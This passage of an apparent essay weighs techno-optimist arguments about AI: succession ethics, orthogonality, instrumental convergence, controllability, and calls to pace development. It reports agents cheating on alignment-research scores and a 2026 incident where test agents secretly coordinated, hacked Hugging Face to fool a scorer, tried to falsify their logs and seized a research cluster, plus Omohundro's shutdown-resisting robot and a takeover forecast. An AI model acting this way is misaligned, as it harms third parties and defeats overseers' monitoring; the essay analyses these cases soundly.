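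*Origins of Life* (2017) argues that selection for fast dissipation alone would favour the simplest replicators, because short molecules copy themselves and break down fastest. This point is more damaging to e/acc, which needs almost the opposite, a trend towards intelligence. *The evolution of complexity and the transition to biochemical life* (2024) likewise cautions that states which produce entropy faster need not be more complex or more probable. Some physicists still defend a principle of maximum entropy production, but *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) says that any such principle must specify whether it covers the organised system, its energy source or both.

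### From what physics favours to what people should do

Even if physics did favour civilisations that use more energy, it wouldn't follow that people should build them. A reader of the notes by Beff Jezos imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that nature also used to kill a large share of children, and people were right to stop it. The essay adds that if people can choose whether to follow the universe's preference, as they can't with gravity, that preference can't be very strong.

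Beff Jezos moves from a claim about physics to a claim about value by changing a word. When he describes the physics, he says matter converts free energy into entropy, but when he states the movement's aim, he says civilisations convert it into "utility". Utility is worth having by definition, but entropy isn't. The Sun converts far more energy into waste heat than any civilisation does, and people don't value it for that reason.

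An accelerationist can reply that values evolve too, and that the ones that survive will be those that help their holders grow. This may be true, but it only predicts which values will spread. Conquerors have often succeeded in spreading their values, and people can still judge those values wrong.

### Whether replacement could be no loss

A better argument for succession doesn't need any thermodynamics:

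1. The material that a mind is made of doesn't affect its moral worth.
2. Some machine minds could have more of whatever gives minds their worth, such as happiness or understanding.
3. Nothing is lost overall if a more valuable population replaces a less valuable one.
4. Replacing humans with such machines could therefore be no loss.

The claim that a mind's material doesn't matter morally is plausible. If a woman discovered that her oldest friend had a silicon brain, but that he loved and suffered as she had always thought, she would still have to keep her promises to him. Whether silicon can support love and suffering at all is a harder question.

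David Chalmers has argued that a machine can be conscious, using a case much like Moravec's surgery. If a person's neurons are replaced one by one with chips that respond identically, they will behave and describe their experience exactly as before. If their consciousness had faded, they would be completely wrong about their experience while still thinking clearly, which Chalmers finds implausible. John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical wiring, think an ordinary computer could simulate a whole brain and experience almost nothing.

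Even if Chalmers is right, his case covers only close copies of brains, which today's AI systems aren't. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues checked AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

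Beff Jezos sees no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but feel nothing, because he expects conscious ones to outcompete them. He gives no evidence for this. If a zombie could do everything a conscious machine does, competition would favour neither, or would favour the zombie if consciousness used extra energy.

Uncertainty about consciousness affects the second premise too. Suppose machines would have 1,000 times as much value as humanity if they were conscious and none if they weren't. Someone who maximises expected value should accept replacement whenever the chance that they are conscious exceeds 0.1 per cent, even if this would very probably leave a universe in which nobody feels anything. Learning more about consciousness first would be much safer, and Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste supports such a delay.

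The third premise treats people as containers for value, so it permits killing them as long as this creates more value elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a government could painlessly kill a village of contented people if it then raised a larger and happier population there. Most people would say that this wrongs the villagers, however happy the newcomers are. Existing people have plans and a claim not to be killed for someone else's benefit, whereas unbuilt machines have no claim to exist. Few people would trade a friend for a slightly kinder one, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen also thought that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could swap them for something somewhat better.

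These objections are weaker against a gradual succession. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without anyone being killed or forced out. People who care about human languages, families and traditions would still lose something that a machine's happiness couldn't replace.

The argument also leaves out the possibility of coexistence. Its first two premises support creating machine minds, but they give no reason to remove humans. If the machines settled the whole supercluster that Bostrom describes and left the Sun to humans, they would give up about a ten-trillionth of its stars. An advocate of outright replacement has to show that humans and machines could not share the supercluster even on those terms.

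### A quarrel among optimists

Andreessen rejects succession. In his October manifesto, he calls the combination of technology and markets "the techno-capital machine" and says it "works for us". He credits the phrase to Nick Land, a British philosopher who expected technology and capital to leave humanity behind. The manifesto's "patron saints" also include Beff Jezos, who has no particular allegiance to biological life. Andreessen and Jezos both demand growth, but they disagree about who should ultimately benefit from it.

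Beff Jezos may be closer to Andreessen than his notes suggest. A comment on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports his view that AI wouldn't kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value. On that view, consciousness is the measure of a good future, so energy use matters only as a means to it. He still argues for acceleration, most recently under his own name in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate with Vitalik Buterin, founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

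The early Yudkowsky was more willing than Andreessen to consider humanity's end. Under globalism, singularitarians could even expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as they expected to die too. He called this a "Shiva-Singularity", after the Hindu god of destruction, and thought all of humanity might share it as a goal, though he did not hope for it. He also supposed that if superintelligences were right to break people up for their atoms, people who fully understood the reasons would agree. But such hypothetical agreement does not amount to actual consent.

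Sutton and Andreessen both oppose centralised control of AI, but they disagree about what should happen once advanced AI is built. Andreessen promises that the machines will serve people, while Sutton thinks it would be wrong to keep the most powerful ones as servants.

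## Whether more intelligent machines would be safe

Whether machines serve people or succeed them, the result will be good only if the machines behave well. Optimists have given very different reasons for expecting that they will. The young Yudkowsky thought greater intelligence would bring better morals. Andreessen thinks a machine wants nothing and so can't turn against anyone. The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope accept that a machine could have dangerous aims, but think training gives people enough control to make this unlikely.

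### Whether intelligence brings better morals

Yudkowsky was a teenager in 1996 when he urged people to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He was confident because he assumed three things:

1. Some acts are really right or wrong, whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would find out which.
3. Once it had found out, it would do what is right.

If all three are true, nobody has to design a machine's morals, and the only remaining problem is to build it soon. *The Plan to Singularity* therefore covered the technologies, effort and resources this would take, and proposed starting an AI industry.

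In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on a paper about building a transhuman AI to write "a small subpaper" on making one friendly. He announced the result, *Creating Friendly AI*, in an April 2001 email titled *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* It had taken him eight months and was more than twice as long as the rest of the original paper. *Creating Friendly AI* examines how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a person's and how far designers could choose those differences. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans.

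Eliezer Yudkowsky once wanted a superintelligence and thought that good design could make it kind. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies grow their systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody chooses the goals those systems end up with.

By 2001 he no longer believed that intelligence alone would give a machine good morals, and by 2025 he no longer believed that people could do so with current methods either. Belrose and Pope can agree with him about intelligence but disagree about current methods.

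### The orthogonality thesis

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong credits Bostrom with formalising the main objection to the young Yudkowsky's view. This objection, the orthogonality thesis, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve it.

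A standard model of rational choice shows why the two might be independent. An agent considers each action *a* open to it and picks the one with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

where *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that the action leads to outcome *o*, *U*(*o*) is how much the agent values that outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and thinks of more actions, but neither improvement changes *U*. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of *U* in a chess program, it would try to lose, with all the skill it had used to win.

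In real minds, goals may not be fully separate from intelligence. People often change what they want as they learn more, and someone who finds out how farms treat pigs may stop wanting bacon. But she probably cared about suffering already and only learned what that required. A machine that didn't care about suffering could learn the same facts without changing its goals.

Some philosophers object that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without having some motivation not to do it. On their view, a superintelligence that fully understood morality would have to care about it. They may be right about moral judgement, but that offers little protection. A confidence trickster can predict what his victims will think is wrong and use that knowledge to cheat them. A machine with the same kind of knowledge could be just as dangerous, whether or not philosophers would say that it understood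 morality.

Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, both as mathematical ideals that nobody could build and as physically possible machines. He then argues that if people could build a human-level AI, they could give it any of a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or through other machines.

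The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent machine could have, so it can't show that dangerous goals are likely. Companies train their models on human writing and then reward them for being helpful, so the models' goals are not chosen at random from all possible goals. But the thesis does mean that optimists can't assume a machine will be good because it is intelligent. They have to explain how it will get good goals.

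### Why different goals could cause the same trouble

Omohundro (2008) argued that even a robot built to play chess would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because they would help it win at chess.

Suppose the robot values only winning, and expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running. A 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off tonight lowers its expected wins by 100. The robot will therefore disable the switch if doing so means giving up fewer than 100 wins, even if it has no fear of death. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. Agents with very different final goals therefore tend to pursue the same intermediate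 ones, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence.

The conclusion depends on what kind of goal the machine has. A robot whose goal was to win one game, and which gave great weight to its owner's instructions, would gain little by disabling its off switch. Steve Omohundro allows for this with his phrase about special precautions. His argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that pursue a goal for a long time by any available means, and companies have recently been training AI agents to be more persistent.

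### Whether a program can want anything

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", in a passage quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). He argues that AI is "math – code – computers" and, unlike animals, did not evolve to fight for survival. Fortune reported that he told an interviewer AI is only a "technical development" that responds to prompts.

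A heat-seeking missile isn't alive and feels nothing, but it still turns when its target turns. For questions of safety, a system has a goal if it chooses actions for their likely effect on some outcome, and looks for another way when something blocks the first. A chess program meets this standard, and knowing that it consists of mathematics doesn't make it easier to beat. If consisting of mathematics meant that a program couldn't have goals, consisting of chemistry would mean that a brain couldn't have them either, yet people want things.

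Evolution and training both produce goal-directed behaviour. Reinforcement learning, for example, makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. Engineers write the training program but don't specify the resulting behaviour, and they may not know what it is until they test it. Andreessen is right that people build AI, but that doesn't mean they have chosen everything it will try to do.

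Part of his argument is sound. Animals fear death and compete for status because this helped their ancestors reproduce. AI has no such ancestry, so there is little reason to expect it to hate people or want power for its own sake. Anyone who predicts that AI will be dangerous has to explain where the dangerous aim would come from. Omohundro argues that it could arise as a means to some harmless-looking end. It could also arise if training rewards the wrong thing.

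Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster is also reasonable for a model that answers one question and stops, because such a model has little opportunity to pursue anything. The comparison fit most AI in June 2023, when he made it, better than it fits agents that work on a problem for days.

### The case that AI is easy to control

Belrose and Pope set out the most developed case for optimism in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, according to a reply by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes is much more pessimistic but welcomed the essay as a serious contribution.

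Some techno-optimists compare how people control AI with how they control each other. Parents and employers can only reward, punish and persuade from the outside, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. Unlike parents or governments, AI developers can read and change every number inside a model, and training adjusts all of those numbers towards the behaviour the developers reward. Developers can also test the same model in thousands of invented situations without it remembering any of them, and restore an earlier copy if they dislike the result.

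Optimists have an answer to the objection that users often jailbreak models, or trick them into breaking their makers' rules. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI is easy to control by Pope and Belrose*, the Alignment Forum's copy of Byrnes's post, points out that a person has to carry out the jailbreak, so the model hasn't freed itself and is still under human control, though not by the person its makers intended.

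Critics reply that developers can control a model's behaviour without controlling its aims. Suppose one model is honest because it values honesty, and another because honesty has always been rewarded. They behave identically in training but may diverge later, when a lie would bring a greater reward and nobody would notice. Reading every number in a model doesn't reveal which kind it is, because researchers understand only a little of what the numbers do. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* similarly argues that a system can learn what people value without adopting those values. It adds that success in controlling systems weaker than people is poor evidence about systems far more capable than they are.

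Much of the disagreement may come from the two sides having different systems in mind. Another commenter on Byrnes's post is very optimistic about language models that are not much smarter than the smartest humans, but worries about systems that are much smarter. Optimists can answer that if human-level models are safe, they can help people align the next generation, which can help with the one after that. This plan needs machines that are good at alignment research, and in 2026 researchers began to test whether they are.

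### Machines that do alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten common faults in language models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the research literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared its score with the others.

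Every fault had three to five tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

They then combined the results as a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on a third would have an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to improve on every test. They never saw the test questions, and one further test for each fault was hidden from them entirely.

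The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

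Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company could afford many more attempts with agents. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

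In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents again outperformed human researchers. This experiment is closer to the problem of superintelligence, because people who try to supervise a superintelligence will be in the position of the weaker model.

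These results support Belrose and Pope, and they undermine the view that alignment research can't keep up for lack of people. They also come largely from Anthropic, which would benefit if the problem were easy. More importantly, every fault in the main experiment already had a test, and Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because work on them was safer to automate. Where no test exists and people have to judge the work themselves, an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. A superintelligence that behaved well only while it was weak would be such a case, since no current test could reliably expose it.

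The agents sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4 per cent, or about 38, in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and others concealed a step that broke the rules. The detected rate is low, but the amount of cheating that the monitors missed is unknown.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

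Cheating did far more damage in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, running their own code on its servers and taking some private data. No human had told the agents to communicate or to attack the company.

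Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Because there was so much to read, they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say they noted any cut that was important to their conclusions.

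The trouble started with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one that some model had solved.

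Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. They then read about the test and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they got the answer. Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

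Some of the agents noticed they were going too far. In its reasoning, one described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to harm real infrastructure until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. Some agents ended their runs early, at the risk of failing their tasks, so that the others could learn from what happened.

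The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small, fairly obvious tests of one method. Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, because they were trying to fool the scorer. But people rely on the same records, so a method that fools the scorer may also fool them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

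### What each side should have expected

Few of the people in this debate made forecasts precise enough to score, but their views do lead to different expectations.

| View | What to expect | What happened in July |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence brings better morals | Agents that reason more overreach less | Agents that reasoned more were more likely to join in |
| AI is code and wants nothing | Agents pursue nothing beyond their instructions | Hundreds pursued a plan that no human had given them |
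| Training gives people control | Agents do what training rewarded | They did, and training had sometimes rewarded cheating |
| Goal-driven systems seek power as a means | Agents gather access and resist being stopped | They gathered access, but some simply waited when shut out |

The extra reasoning did not make the agents behave better, which counts against moral convergence, but less than it first appears to. An agent that reasons for longer also has more time to come across other agents' messages, and a believer in convergence can say that today's systems are nowhere near superintelligent.

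Andreessen's view fits this evidence worst, because the agents did not need hatred of people or a drive to survive to attack a company. He can fairly point out that they showed no such hatred, and that those which ended their own runs hardly behaved like animals fighting to survive.

The evidence on training supports Belrose and Pope's premise more than their conclusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent whose task was to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behavior. During one training run for the main model in the attack, agents became steadily more likely to probe off-limits parts of their environment. Training evidently strongly affects what a model does, but it gives developers control only if they know what they are rewarding, and across millions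 of attempts they often don't.

Omohundro has the best claim to have predicted the attack, since he wrote in 2008 that goal-driven systems would break into other machines and acquire resources. His prediction fits only some of the agents' behavior. When Hugging Face shut them out, some turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster, but others reported the lockout to fellow agents or waited for the service to return.

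### Bad aims or careless engineering

OpenAI made ordinary mistakes. It gave persistent agents tasks they may have had no honest way to complete, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't realise what this meant, and the tests resumed. *What happened OpenAI and HuggingFace*, a critical commentary, concludes that the company's security, infrastructure and supervision all failed. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

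These failures explain how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. The agents were trying to pass the test by any means, and some later seemed to care more about helping the group than about their own tasks. OpenAI wanted neither of these aims. The incident therefore shows both bad aims and careless engineering, and much of the carelessness was in how the company had produced the aims.

The aims may not have been very deep. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents became more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software from the company's coding product. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks alignment is tractable, because it suggests that the models mostly respect clearly stated limits. But a hundredfold reduction from 700 agents still leaves seven, and a single agent set up the message board that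 the attackers used. A low rate of misbehaviour is less reassuring when each agent can pass on its discoveries to all the others. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reports that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do.

Better security would help too, and OpenAI paused some of its work while it improved its security. But the researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. As models improve, they get better at finding the remaining gaps, but a model that wasn't trying to get out wouldn't look for them.

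Developers' own risk ratings are little help in judging a model's aims. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks. This rating describes how much damage the model could do, not whether it would try. METR, which considers both, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

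The July attack doesn't clearly change this, since the agents seem to have sought access mostly to improve a test score. But Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company, and that these copies could then corrupt the company's later models. Her percentage is an impression, because nobody knows how many steps such a takeover would need, but her forecast about secret copies is specific enough to test.

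A commenter on Cotra's post prefers the simpler explanation that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found it useful to communicate and hide information. This is probably true of most of them, but it is only partly reassuring, because Omohundro's chess robot becomes dangerous in the same way. Still, if the agents wanted nothing beyond the task, fairer tasks, better rewards and permission to give up should prevent many such incidents.

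Investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives because the agents had written out their reasoning in fairly plain language. METR found in June that the most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. However, the monitors in use varied in quality, and agents could disable or fool some of them. If a later model could plan an attack without writing the plan down, investigators would have to infer its aims from its actions, and it might already have falsified the record of what it did.

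## Whether development should be slowed, and by whom

On 12 September 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing, and says it doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei is one of the best-known optimists about AI, and he still expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

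He gives two reasons. Since the summer, AI has advanced much faster, mainly because it helps to build the next generation of AI. He also fears that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators: each leading company gives outside experts the kind of access that employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
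2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's advice to move fast and then pause.

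Many of his opponents replied with arguments that optimists had used for years.

### Precaution and proaction

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that the precautionary principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", and he blames it for holding back nuclear power.

The precautionary principle comes in several strengths. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A much stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. Andreessen is right about the strong version, because nobody could have shown that fire was safe. The Rio version would have allowed people to use fire, perhaps with a precaution such as keeping water nearby.

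The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that the strong version of the precautionary principle is also self-defeating, because bans carry risks too. A country that replaces nuclear power with coal, for example, exposes its people to dirtier air.

Max More proposed an alternative in 2004, the proactionary principle. It starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate, and asks anyone who wants to restrict a technology to do the following:

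- judge the risks by the available science and not by public alarm;
- count the costs of the restriction, including the opportunities it closes off;
- keep the measures in proportion to how likely and how large the harm is;
- protect people's freedom to experiment.

This moves the burden of proof from the inventor to whoever wants to restrict the invention. It suits technologies that people can improve by trial and error. Early aeroplane crashes killed a few people at a time, and engineers learned from the wreckage. Trial and error would not work for a machine that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

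But More's principle doesn't rule out slowing development. Its third demand permits strong measures against a fairly small chance of an enormous harm. People who accept the principle can still disagree about how likely the harm is and what to do while evidence is limited.

Optimists can also point out that AI companies have raised false alarms. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model about nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. But as The Indian Express notes, today's systems can run code and coordinate with other agents, which GPT-2 could not. The episode is a reason to check the companies' warnings, but it doesn't show that the latest ones are false.

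### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen borrows a theory of regulation from the economist Bruce Yandle. When American communities restricted alcohol sales, Baptists supported the rules on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the rules removed their legal competitors. Andreessen casts people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and company heads who want rules that would keep out start-ups and open-source rivals as the bootleggers. He expects the bootleggers to get their way, as he thinks the big banks did after the 2008 financial crisis.

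Several people made the same charge against Amodei. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian company Cohere, called them "a cartel by any other name". Shortly before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had argued that AI companies stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products, according to The Indian Express.

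The suspicion is reasonable, because rivals who agree to limit what they produce normally break competition law. Amodei wants the government to allow some such agreements. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working together on safety would bring antitrust investigations. An article in Lawfare calls a coordinated pause the most acute form of this problem. Altman endorsed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and he said companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin.

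But the fact that some supporters of regulation would profit from it doesn't show that AI is harmless. Critics of the rules have money at stake too, since Huang sells the chips and Andreessen invests in start-ups. It is more useful to ask which companies a rule would bind. Amodei would apply his only to the leading companies, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt smaller ones. This protects most start-ups, but it helps a company like Cohere less, because the rules would apply to it as soon as it began to catch up.

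Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and was about to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself. The argument about regulatory capture is therefore a stronger objection to letting companies write the rules than to having rules.

Giving the power to officials creates a different problem, which is how to hold them accountable. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile report on a later essay by Amodei, reports an objection from the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Courts and elections are the usual answer, though both are slow compared with AI.

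### Whether each company should decide for itself

Sacks also asked why the companies needed a law, since nothing prevented them from agreeing not to build superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said his company had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same. Huang thinks companies should slow down if they believe their own systems are becoming uncontrollable.

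This would work if the company that took a risk also bore the harm. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company's servers, and a worse accident could hurt people who have never used AI. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he nonetheless thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during testing.

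### Whether rivals would stop

Trump rejected the slowdown mainly because of China. He called Huang during Huang's appearance at a technology conference, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump told the audience that fears of robots taking over were "a hoax" and that "whoever wins AI wins".

A simple calculation shows when this argument works. Suppose American and Chinese companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 19 per cent. If the Americans slow down and halve their risk, the total falls to 14.5 per cent, even if the Chinese risk stays the same. But if the delay puts a more careless Chinese company in front and doubles the Chinese risk to 20 per cent, the total rises to 24 per cent. A rival's refusal to stop is therefore a good reason to keep going only if slowing down would make the rival considerably more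 dangerous.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. He wants an extra year or two for safety work, which is longer than the lead, so he needs China either to agree to slow down or to be unable to keep up. He proposes limiting its supply of chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the United States Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

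The American government has moved the other way. In January 2026, Trump was easing a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology, but that is an odd reason to sell the other side its most important input if you believe that the winner takes everything.

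Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's precautions are far too weak, is less worried about China than Amodei is. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he doubts that Chinese companies would advance the frontier much if American companies slowed down. His doubt is plausible for companies that mostly copy American methods, but less so for any that can make their own discoveries.

Chip controls also make agreement harder. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the rivalry partly to the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI will win. If leaders on both sides dropped that belief, each would have less reason to race. The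 two governments have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't limit research.

### Whether the technology is coming anyway

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argued in a 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written", that AI development is inevitable. Its founders include Erdil and Besiroglu, who earlier studied explosive growth. The essay compares humanity to a stream that follows the easiest path into a valley, rather than a ship whose captain can choose a course.

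Mechanize draws its evidence from the history of invention. Different people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that no single inventor was indispensable. Civilisations in Europe and the Americas developed farming, cities and writing without any contact with each other. Mechanize concludes that full automation will come whatever people decide, and that people can only choose whether to bring it about themselves or wait for others to do so.

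This is good evidence that a useful technology will usually appear somewhere, but much weaker evidence about when. The civilisations of the Americas developed many of the same things as those of Eurasia, but sometimes thousands of years later. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, yet nobody there seems to have built carts. Amodei asks for a delay of a year or two, which is far too short for the history of civilisations to rule out.

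AI may also be easier to delay than most inventions, because training a leading model takes a huge number of advanced chips and few companies can afford them. Policing those companies would be more feasible than policing every forge in medieval Europe. This could change if better methods let people train dangerous models cheaply.

Mechanize's argument also doesn't show that speeding up automation is good, because an inevitable outcome can still be worth delaying. A doctor who can't cure a patient may be able to give her another ten years. Someone who wants to hasten automation has to give separate reasons why it would be better sooner.

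### Whether many AIs are safer than a few

Many optimists fear concentrated power more than they fear AI. They argue that if thousands of companies and individuals have capable systems, no single machine or government can dominate the rest, and defenders can use AI against attackers. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, accepted "deliberate pacing" for alignment but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI. Clément Delangue, of Hugging Face, said that a few laboratories working behind closed doors would not solve AI safety. Jack Dorsey, the former head of Twitter, supports outside testing of dangerous capabilities and wants strong open-source competitors.

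They are right that secrecy and concentration are dangerous. Outside researchers find faults that a company has missed or would prefer to hide. But spreading a capability helps only if defence is easier than attack. Suppose 1,000 groups can each design a deadly virus, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of releasing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 63 per cent. With five groups, it is about 0.5 per cent. A thousand other groups with equally good AI could not stop the virus unless they could make and distribute a vaccine in time.

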